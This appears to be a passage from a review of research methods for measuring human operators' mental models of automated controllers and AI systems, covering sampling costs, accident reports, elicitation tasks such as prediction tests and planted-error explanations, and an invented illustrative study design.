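Mental models change even when nobody asks about them. Rouse and Morris doubt that a mental model is a single, fixed thing that a good enough method could capture. They cite three studies in which students kept mistaken ideas about motion after college courses taught them the correct theory. An operator could likewise have two incompatible beliefs about manual mode, one from the training course and one from years of watching the level stay steady. A correct answer in the classroom would then be evidence of what the operator knows,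 but it would poorly predict what they will expect on a night shift.

The timing of a test can also change its result. Rouse and Morris describe a 1959 study by Williams and Whitmore of technicians who looked for faults in electronic equipment. Immediately after training, their knowledge of theory was at its best and their fault-finding was at its worst. Three years later, the reverse was true. Someone who tested only the technicians' knowledge of theory would have concluded that they were getting worse at their job.

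Users' mental models change too, but a researcher can often follow users from the beginning, as Beggiato and Krems did with drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control. To study experienced operators, a researcher has to find people who already have years of practice or pay for the practice.

### The cost of experienced operators

Sheridan and Hennessy argue that most studies of supervisory control need skilled operators, or people with equivalent training. They reject students as subjects for studies of decision-making because students lack an operator's training and won't have to live with the results of their decisions.

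Henk Stassen, an engineer at the workshop, estimated that a participant typically needs at least 100 to 400 hours of experience. Training 20 people from scratch would take at least 2,000 to 8,000 hours before the researcher could measure their mental models. Someone studying a popular chatbot can instead recruit people who already use it.

Because training costs so much, the workshop's report recommends using few people and putting each of them through both the experimental and control conditions. This reduces the effect of individual differences, but it means testing everyone at least twice. If the first test might change the answers to the second, the researcher has to test separate groups instead, which takes many more people.

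Suppose test scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ on both occasions, and a person's two scores correlate at $r$. If $n$ people take both tests, the variance of their average change is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}.$$

If the researcher instead splits $n$ people into two equal groups and tests each group once, the variance of the difference between the groups is $4\sigma^2/n$. For the same precision, this design needs $2/(1-r)$ times as many people as the first. With a correlation of 0.7, that is 6.7 times as many, or about 133 people instead of 20. It is hard to find another hundred airline pilots, whereas another hundred chatbot users may be easy to find online. So although questions can influence anyone's answers, the problem is much harder to avoid with operators.

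Industrial operators are also hard to combine into one large group. Sheridan and Hennessy note that no two process plants are alike, and that plants differ in management style, training and operating philosophy. A test written for one tank controller may be useless at the next plant. Sheridan and Hennessy say that aircraft may differ less. This could help explain why so much of the evidence comes from pilots, since many fly the same type of aircraft and can be tested with the same scenario.

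Small numbers are less of an obstacle when the question is about a single plant. If all 20 operators at a plant take a test on manual mode, the result describes those 20 people without sampling error, but a researcher couldn't assume that operators elsewhere would do equally well.

Researchers can also reach operators more cheaply by adding experiments to the annual or refresher training that experienced operators already do on simulators, as Sheridan and Hennessy suggest. They cite research on nuclear power plants by Woods and colleagues (1982) that did this. The employer has then already paid for the simulator and the operators' time. Cost is therefore an obstacle, but how large it is depends on funding and on how the research is organised.

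In the meta-analysis of levels of automation that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised, only four of the 18 studies used participants who weren't students. This small sample supports the view that direct evidence is scarce mainly because professionals are generally hard to recruit. If the main obstacle were the difficulty of measuring mental models, we would expect far more professionals in studies that didn't try to measure them.

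### Access and software updates

An employer can refuse to let researchers question its staff. A company that has certified its operators as competent may not want a study to show that half of them misunderstand manual mode. Operators may also worry about who will see their scores. Sheridan and Hennessy advise researchers to combine the errors they record, so that an error is difficult to trace to one person.

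Refusals don't usually lead to publications, so it is hard to say how much evidence has been lost this way. Sponsors can also keep results to themselves. The report on mental models that Borders, Klein and Besuijen wrote for the Center for Operator Performance remains unpublished, so some evidence may exist without being public. But one unpublished report isn't enough to tell how common this is, and companies sometimes cooperate, as did the airline whose pilots answered Sarter and Woods's questionnaire.

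Software updates are a more recent problem. If an update made the tank controller return to automatic mode by itself when the sensor signal came back, an operator who correctly said before the update that it stays in manual would be wrong to say so afterward. The researcher has to rerun every case when an AI system is updated, but for a controller with written rules only has to replace the questions that the update affects.

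Software updates can't explain much of the older scarcity. The experts in 1983 already considered operators' mental models hard to measure, before companies could send new software to a control room overnight. Chatbots and other AI products are also among the systems that change most often, and researchers have studied their users extensively.

### Why researchers measure performance instead

Performance is an attractive substitute for direct questions because a computer can record it without interrupting the operator. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) cites a study by Bansal and colleagues that used people's performance to indicate how accurate their mental models of an AI were. The paper argues that records of how people play a game with an AI can add to what they say as evidence of their mental models.

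A game can produce a steady stream of choices, but an automated plant may not. Sheridan and Hennessy note that people make markedly fewer control actions per hour as they become more skilled. An expert at the tank might do nothing for an hour because the controller is working properly, and someone who doesn't understand the controller at all might leave the same record.

Rouse and Morris give another reason why operators' actions are hard to interpret. They argue that inferring a mental model from behaviour works best when a task leaves people little choice, since researchers can then assume that people have adapted to the task's demands. In their scheme, supervisory control gives people more discretion than manual control. They also observe that automation increasingly takes over the more constrained parts of a job and leaves people with those that require more judgement. If they are right,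 researchers will be able to infer less about what operators understand from their actions as plants become more automated.

Performance can also be hard to measure. In a realistic simulator, each operator's actions change what happens next, so two runs of the same scenario soon diverge. Sheridan and Hennessy say that researchers often rely on observation and describe performance in terms specific to one system, which makes the results hard to generalise. Convenience is therefore a better explanation for why researchers use performance scores in games and simple laboratory tasks than for why they use them in control rooms.

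Tests of knowledge also predicted performance poorly. Rouse and Morris cite five process-control studies in which teaching people the underlying theory did not improve their performance, and sometimes made it worse. In two studies, scores on tests of fundamental understanding did not correlate significantly with how well people controlled a process. Foley reached a similar conclusion about tests of theory and job knowledge in a 1977 review of seven fault-finding studies. These findings would have given a training manager in 1985 good reason to spend money on simulator sessions instead of tests.

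But much of this evidence is about textbook knowledge, such as thermodynamics and fluid mechanics. An operator may understand why liquid drains faster from a fuller tank without knowing that the valve stays put in manual mode. Kieras drew a similar distinction in his work on device models. The studies are therefore a good argument against testing operators on physics, but a much weaker one against asking them what their automation will do. Foley's finding is more worrying, because a test of job knowledge could well include questions about the automation.

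Rouse and Morris also mention research from 1985 in which people controlling a process did not act as they had said they would. This is a reason to be cautious about operators' answers, but these people were describing how they would act, or perhaps how they thought they should act, rather than how the equipment works.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe a method in which operators state the probability of each response the system might make to an action, and the researcher compares these probabilities with what happens. If an operator gives ten predictions a 90 per cent chance each and only six come true, the operator is probably overconfident. When the experts met in 1983, the US Weather Service had already been collecting predictions of this kind from its forecasters for about 15 years and giving them some feedback.

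Forecasters are easier to test because their predictions can be checked against the weather every day, whereas a sensor at a plant may fail only once in several years. To test operators as often, a plant would need a simulator or written cases. Still, the forecasting example suggests that habit explains part of the scarcity. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy also found that research communities tend to follow their own customs when choosing a method, which supports this explanation, although their finding comes from studies of AI systems. Researchers who have always measured response times and errors may continue to do so out of habit.

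### What accident reports can show

Accident reports describe working operators using real equipment and facing real consequences, so they may offer evidence that experiments don't. But they are a weak substitute for asking operators, because they often lack the information needed to work out what people believed and cover only the occasions when something went wrong.

Sheridan and Hennessy say that standard incident reports don't routinely contain enough data to analyse how operators and equipment performed together. An analyst needs records of what the system did, and needs to interview operators soon after the event so they can relate what they remember to those records. Even then, operators' memories may be biased. In a 1981 study of failures at nuclear plants, Pew and colleagues had access to only four major events. The reports on these were reasonably complete, but reconstructing the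 decisions in each event still took nearly 120 hours.

Sheridan and Hennessy comment that general conclusions would require far more events. To estimate the share of events that involve a misunderstanding to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, an analyst could need about 96 events. At 120 hours per event, the analysis would take 11,520 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. A prediction test for 96 operators would take a tiny fraction of that time.

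It is also hard to tell from accident reports how common a misunderstanding is. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 tank operators believe that manual mode corrects large drifts. The belief causes trouble only if the sensor fails while the level is rising and the operator is busy, which happens to each operator about once in 20 years. The company would expect about three incidents a year. A manager who read the reports might conclude that a few operators needed retraining, when 60 had the same false belief. The reports would also leave out operators who noticed the problem and corrected it in time, which is why Sheridan and Hennessy want data systems to record recoveries as well as errors.

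After the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, investigators could not ask the pilots what they thought was moving the nose, because everyone on board both aircraft had died. A false sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose down, and the pilots' instruments did not show that reading, but these facts about the aircraft do not establish what the crews understood. Van Paassen and colleagues think a person who could see the reading would probably have recognised the fault. That is a reasonable judgement about a different display, but it is not evidence of what either crew believed.

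Even a clear gap in training does not fully show what operators' mental models were. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) argues that "buggy mental models" played a critical part in an accident, along with culture and legacy systems. He says that there was no suitable training, written guidance or documentation to protect people from the surprise, and that they were unlikely to have learned about it from experience.

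If neither the manual nor the training mentions a behaviour, and operators hardly ever see it, they probably don't know about it. An investigator can find such an omission by reading the manual, but it doesn't show what operators believe instead. If the tank controller's manual didn't mention sensor failures, one operator might think that the valve would keep working after a failure, another might think that it would close, and a third might never have considered the question. None of them would know what the valve does, but only the first two would have a false belief about it.

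Dekker argues that to understand such an accident, investigators should look at culture, cooperation and older systems rather than concentrate on individuals' shortcomings. His account also shows a limit on direct testing, because he describes the risk as undiscovered, and a researcher who relied on the documentation would have had no reason to ask about it. After an accident, researchers can learn which question to ask, but other operators of the same equipment may have read about what happened, so their answers might reveal little about what they knew before it.

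## Proposed designs for gathering direct evidence

Several proposals describe how to question people before an accident, when researchers don't yet know which questions will matter. The most detailed is Hoffman and colleagues' 2018 guide. They designed its tasks for users of AI, but most would work equally well with the operators of a tank controller.

### Hoffman and colleagues' programme

Hoffman and colleagues want a method that is quick, produces answers that are easy to score, and shows both the researcher and the participant what is right and wrong in the participant's understanding. They recommend using more than one task because they don't think any single task is enough.

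They also recommend giving people a structure for their explanations, which they call scaffolding. A researcher might ask someone who has just finished a task to describe the system's main parts or steps, and then to imagine circumstances in which it would give a wrong answer or make a bad decision. In the tank example, the second question could be "Can you think of a situation in which the controller would let the tank overflow?" An operator asked only how the controller works will probably describe how it behaves under normal conditions.

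For prediction tests, the guide calls for a confidence rating and a reason with each answer. Suppose the sensor signal fails while the level is rising, and operators predict what the valve will do. Although the guide doesn't call for it, the Brier score, a penalty that forecasters use, is a simple way to combine each answer with its confidence rating. The score is $(c-o)^2$, where $c$ is the probability the operator gives to the valve staying put and $o$ is 1 if it does stay put and 0 if it doesn't.

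| Prediction | Confidence | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 95% | "It's in manual, so only I can move it" | 0.00 |
| Stays put | 95% | "The motor loses power when the signal fails" | 0.00 |
| Stays put | 55% | "I'm guessing" | 0.20 |
| Opens | 60% | "I think manual still corrects big drifts" | 0.36 |
| Opens | 95% | "Manual corrects big drifts" | 0.90 |

The penalty separates doubt from confident error, which a simple count of correct answers can't do. It doesn't separate the first two operators, though, even though the second wrongly believes the motor has no power. Someone who believes that won't try to move the valve from the control room, and may send a colleague out to the tank instead. This false belief can be detected only from the reason the operator gives, but somebody has to read and classify all the reasons, which takes much longer than marking predictions.

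The researcher then compares the answers with an expert's, for example by calculating the share of propositions that match. Hoffman and colleagues say a good mental model should be correct, comprehensive, coherent and useful. The share of matching propositions measures correctness and comprehensiveness at best. An operator could state five correct propositions about the controller and still not see that two of them together mean the tank can overflow.

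In their guide, Hoffman and colleagues give better evidence for their satisfaction scale than for their mental-model tasks. They asked 35 people at a research meeting to judge the items on the scale, which measures how satisfying an explanation is. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate explanations that were deliberately good or bad. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but, with so few people, not statistically significant by the usual standard. Hoffman and colleagues report no similar trial of the mental-model tasks. The scale can't replace those tasks because it measures only how well people feel they understand.

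*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), the later journal version, likewise leaves the choice of mental-model method to the researcher and describes each method's strengths and weaknesses. That is sensible, since a control room and a chatbot need different tests, but it also lets researchers choose methods whose results nobody can compare.

### ShadowBox and planted errors

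ShadowBox began as a training method. Klein describes it as a way for trainees to learn how experts make sense of a situation, what they pay attention to and why they choose as they do, without an expert present. This suits workplaces where the few experts are busy, because an expert can record their views once for many trainees.

Hoffman and colleagues propose ShadowBox Lite, a shorter version of the ShadowBox method, for studying mental models. The participant reads a question, such as how a car's cruise control works, along with a proposed answer. They list the answer's good and bad points, and then see an expert's list. Comparing the two lists may show them something they had misunderstood.

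The guide's cruise-control example shows how much interpretation the answers need. The sample participant approves of the ideas that the unit has to know the car's speed and that it has to control the throttle or accelerator, which reveals some understanding of the system. The participant also complains that the explanation is too technical, which is a comment on the writing. The last comment is "I do not think the cruise control detects the engine speed." But in the explanation, the unit detects the rotation of the drive shaft and only adjusts the engine speed. The participant may have misread the sentence or misunderstood the system, and the researcher would have to ask which.

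A researcher should collect all the measurements before showing operators the expert's list, because the list teaches them the right answers. Afterwards, the comparison gives operators a quick lesson in return for their time.

In the planted-error task, which the guide calls a "glitch detector", the researcher puts deliberate mistakes into an explanation and asks people to find them. An explanation of the tank controller might include the false sentence "In manual mode, the controller makes only large corrections." An operator who believes this probably won't mark it as a mistake. The task can therefore reveal a belief that the operator has no reason to mention, such as the programmer's belief that a coding agent can't read certain files.

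The researcher has to count false alarms as well as errors found. Suppose an explanation has ten statements, of which four are false. An operator who marks all ten as wrong finds every error but hasn't understood the system. The score should therefore be the percentage of false statements the operator catches minus the percentage of true statements they reject. This operator scores $100 - 100 = 0$. An operator who catches three of the four errors and rejects one of the six true statements scores $75 - 17 = 58$.

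Hoffman and colleagues warn that people may defend a mistaken belief with a "knowledge shield" (Feltovich, Coulson and Spiro, 2001), an argument that lets them keep an oversimplified understanding. An operator who learns that manual mode doesn't correct drifts might reply that the level has always come back by itself, so the label must be slow to update. Recording this argument is useful because the score doesn't capture it, and training that only repeats the rule may not change the operator's mind.

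This design also poses a safety problem when the participants run a real plant. They might remember a planted error as a fact, so the researcher has to correct every error before the participants go back to work.

### What 12 participants can show

Testing people in depth takes time, so Hoffman and colleagues suggest first giving the mental-model tasks to a representative group of 10 to 12 participants. If the quality of their mental models aligned with their performance, later studies might measure performance alone. This would save a lot of money in research on operators, but their guide gives no statistical reason for the group size.

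Suppose 12 operators take a mental-model test and a simulator test, and their scores on the two correlate at $r = 0.5$. To find the range of true correlations compatible with this result, statisticians first convert $r$ to a quantity whose sampling error is close to a normal distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.5}{0.5} = 0.549.$$

The standard error of $z$ is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, which is $1/\sqrt{9} = 0.333$ for 12 people. The 95 per cent interval for $z$ is therefore

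$$0.549 \pm 1.96 \times 0.333, \quad\text{or}\quad -0.104 \text{ to } 1.203.$$

Converting both ends back to correlations gives an interval from about −0.10 to 0.83. This range includes both no correlation between performance and understanding and a very strong one, so the result can't establish that the two agree. The interval narrows slowly as groups get larger.

| Operators tested | 95% interval when the observed correlation is 0.5 |
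|---|---|
| 12 | −0.10 to 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 70 | 0.30 to 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |

Even if the researcher knew that the true correlation between performance and understanding was exactly 0.5, performance would be a poor substitute for a test of understanding. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, one in three operators with above-average performance would have below-average understanding. At a correlation of 0.8, the proportion would still be about one in five.

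Agreement in one set of tasks may also not hold in another. If the simulator sessions are mostly routine, good performance in them is weak evidence that an operator would cope with a failed sensor. The guide itself cites Berry and Broadbent's evidence that good control doesn't require good understanding. Hoffman and colleagues say researchers should test the link between performance and understanding rather than assume it, and they suggest comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers. That advice is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with letting 12 people settle the matter.

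A sample of 12 is much better for finding out which misunderstandings exist. If a share $p$ of all operators hold a false belief, and the test always detects it, the chance of finding at least one of them among 12 chosen at random is $1-(1-p)^{12}$. That is 99 per cent for a belief held by 30 per cent of operators, and 72 per cent for one held by 10 per cent. Finding nobody with the belief is weaker evidence, because even if about 22 per cent of operators held it, there would be a 5 per cent chance that none of the 12 did.

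A single case can also disprove a general claim. If one operator handles every simulated failure well but mistakenly and sincerely believes that manual mode corrects large drifts, then good performance doesn't guarantee correct understanding.

### Guidelines drawn from 88 studies

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy started from how researchers had used the available methods, rather than from the methods themselves, as Hoffman and colleagues did. Their review of 88 studies of AI systems, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, derives nine practical guidelines for eliciting mental models more deliberately and making studies more transparent and easier to compare. The guidelines address problems identified in the review's three main findings, each of which is also relevant to studies of operators.

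The first problem is that a researcher may not make clear whether the study is about one system or a whole class of systems. If a researcher asks operators how "automatic controllers" behave, some will describe the one at the tank and others controllers from an earlier job. The researcher can't fairly mark either set of answers against the tank's design.

A method can also assume too much about the form a mental model takes. Researchers have traditionally distinguished functional models, of how a system behaves, from structural ones, of how it works inside. The review found that studies also describe people as understanding AI by analogy or as if it were human. Operators may understand simpler machines in similar ways. Someone who thinks of the tank controller as a bigger version of the float in a toilet cistern will predict its normal behaviour quite well. But a float needs no electrical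 signal, so the analogy wrongly implies that the valve will keep working when the sensor fails. A scoring sheet that lists only parts and rules would not record the analogy behind this mistake.

The remaining problem is that researchers tend to choose methods by custom. Before collecting data, they can at least write down what belief a task should reveal and why the task is suitable. A card sort for the tank would be hard to justify in this way.

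### A workshop planned for 2027

Some of these issues will come up at a half-day workshop at the 2027 Intelligent User Interfaces conference, a meeting on AI and human-computer interaction. The conference runs from 8 to 11 February in Helsinki, according to SIGCHI's *IUI 2027*, and ACM IUI's *Accepted Workshops* lists the workshop.

Sanchez and colleagues expect 25 to 30 people, including the organisers, at their proposed event. After five short talks, participants will work in pairs for 40 minutes. One person will elicit the other's mental model of either a coding agent, such as Claude Code, or a text-to-image generator, such as DALL-E. The person asking the questions can choose among several methods that the organisers will explain. Small groups will then discuss open questions, including how to study mental models that keep changing as people use a system.

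The exercise should give researchers a sense of what it is like to answer their own questions. It won't show which method is best, because at most 15 pairs will be divided between two systems and several methods, and some combinations may have only one or two pairs. The people asking the questions will also have chosen the methods, and most participants will be researchers, who probably know more about AI than most users do. Sanchez and colleagues plan to publish the papers, the materials, summaries of the discussions and, with consent, what the pairs produce. Other researchers could then at least see how different methods represent people's understanding of the same coding agent.

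Block and Ragan's *Micro-entries* proposes tracking how people's understanding of a system develops by asking them to describe and explain the patterns they notice many times while they use it. Block and Ragan also present the repeated entries as a way to encourage reflection and a better understanding of the system's limits. This is useful for training but makes measurement harder, because an operator who writes 20 entries about a controller may end up understanding it better than colleagues who wrote none.

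### An illustrative study of operators

The following illustrative design combines these proposals with lessons from earlier studies. The plants, the controller and the numbers are invented.

A company runs several plants that use the same tank-level controller, LC-101, with the same settings. It plans to replace version 1 of the controller's software with version 2. The researcher wants to know whether a short test can identify operators who misunderstand what LC-101 does when something fails.

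*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* lists a system's limits and boundary conditions among the things a good mental model helps a person understand. The reference model here consists almost entirely of these. It covers only behaviour that could lead to an overflow or an empty tank, and leaves out where the control unit is and how the motor works.

| Situation | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works, automatic mode | The valve corrects the level | Same |
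| Sensor signal fails | The controller switches to manual and the valve stays put | Same |
| Sensor signal returns | The controller stays in manual until the operator selects automatic | **Automatic mode resumes by itself** |
| Valve motor loses power | The valve stays put in either mode | Same |
| Sensor sticks at a normal reading | The controller stays in automatic and responds to the false level | Same |

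Engineers produce each situation on a test rig and record what happens, so the answers don't depend on the manual being right.

The researcher first asks 12 operators to explain LC-101 as if to a new colleague, and then asks them how it could fail. The aim is to collect misunderstandings in the operators' own words and discover any behaviour missing from the reference model. The researcher doesn't calculate correlations from this group.

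Another 70 operators then do two elicitation tasks. In the prediction test, they give a prediction, a confidence rating and a reason for each of 24 cases. Sixteen are boundary cases, four for each of the failure situations in the table. Four are routine, and four look like failures but aren't. The other task uses an explanation of LC-101 containing 12 statements, four of them deliberately false. The false statements come from the interviews, one for each failure situation. Half of the operators start with the prediction test and half with the explanation, since task order can affect the answers. The researcher reports results separately for each situation, without an overall score.

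On the same day, each operator also completes a session in a control-room simulator. The sensor signal fails twice, the first time without comment and the second time with a colleague saying that LC-101 has gone to manual. The instructor ends the first failure before the operator can learn from the rising level that the valve isn't moving. After the second failure, the signal returns and the operator has to select automatic mode again. The session also includes a pump failure unrelated to LC-101. The observers don't know how the operators performed on the elicitation tasks.

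Half of the operators do the simulator session before the tasks, and half do it afterwards. If those who did the tasks first handle the failures better, the tasks probably taught them something or made them more alert. At the end of the study day, all the operators compare their answers with an expert's, as in ShadowBox Lite, and the researcher corrects the planted errors before anyone returns to a shift.

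The second round takes place before any plant installs version 2. The researcher loads the new software into the simulator and briefs half of the operators on the change before the test. The others are briefed straight after it, so nobody runs the real plant without the briefing. Each operator answers a set of cases they haven't seen. There are two sets, and half of the operators had each one in the first round, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets isn't mistaken for a change between rounds. Thirty operators who missed the first round also take part, half of them briefed before the test. Comparing them with the returning operators shows how much the earlier testing affected the returning group.

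If the test works, the briefed operators should change their answers about what happens when the signal returns and keep their other answers much the same. Unbriefed operators should give the old answer, which is now wrong. In the simulator, they may still be adjusting the valve by hand when automatic mode resumes and starts moving it too.

The researcher should write down in advance which results would count against the test. The most damaging result would be for operators who expect manual mode to correct large drifts to start moving the valve as soon after the colleague's announcement as operators who know the valve stays put. With 70 operators, a correlation of zero between test scores and simulator results would have a 95 per cent interval from about −0.23 to 0.23, so the test would be little use for predicting who will cope. This conclusion holds only if the operators differ in what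 they know. If 69 of the 70 gave the right answer, the study could hardly find a correlation, however good the test was.

If the test's scores predicted how well operators handled the pump failure as strongly as how well they handled LC-101, that would also count against the test, because it would probably be measuring general competence or alertness. A briefing that improved answers about every situation would raise the same suspicion. If the briefing changed no answers, either the operators hadn't taken it in or the test can't detect a new belief. Asking operators a few questions straight after the briefing would help to tell which.

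The two elicitation tasks could also give contradictory results. An operator might predict that the valve will not move in manual mode and then accept the planted statement that manual mode makes large corrections. A few cases could come from careless reading. If there were many such cases, the researcher couldn't say what those operators believe, even if results from one task predicted their performance.
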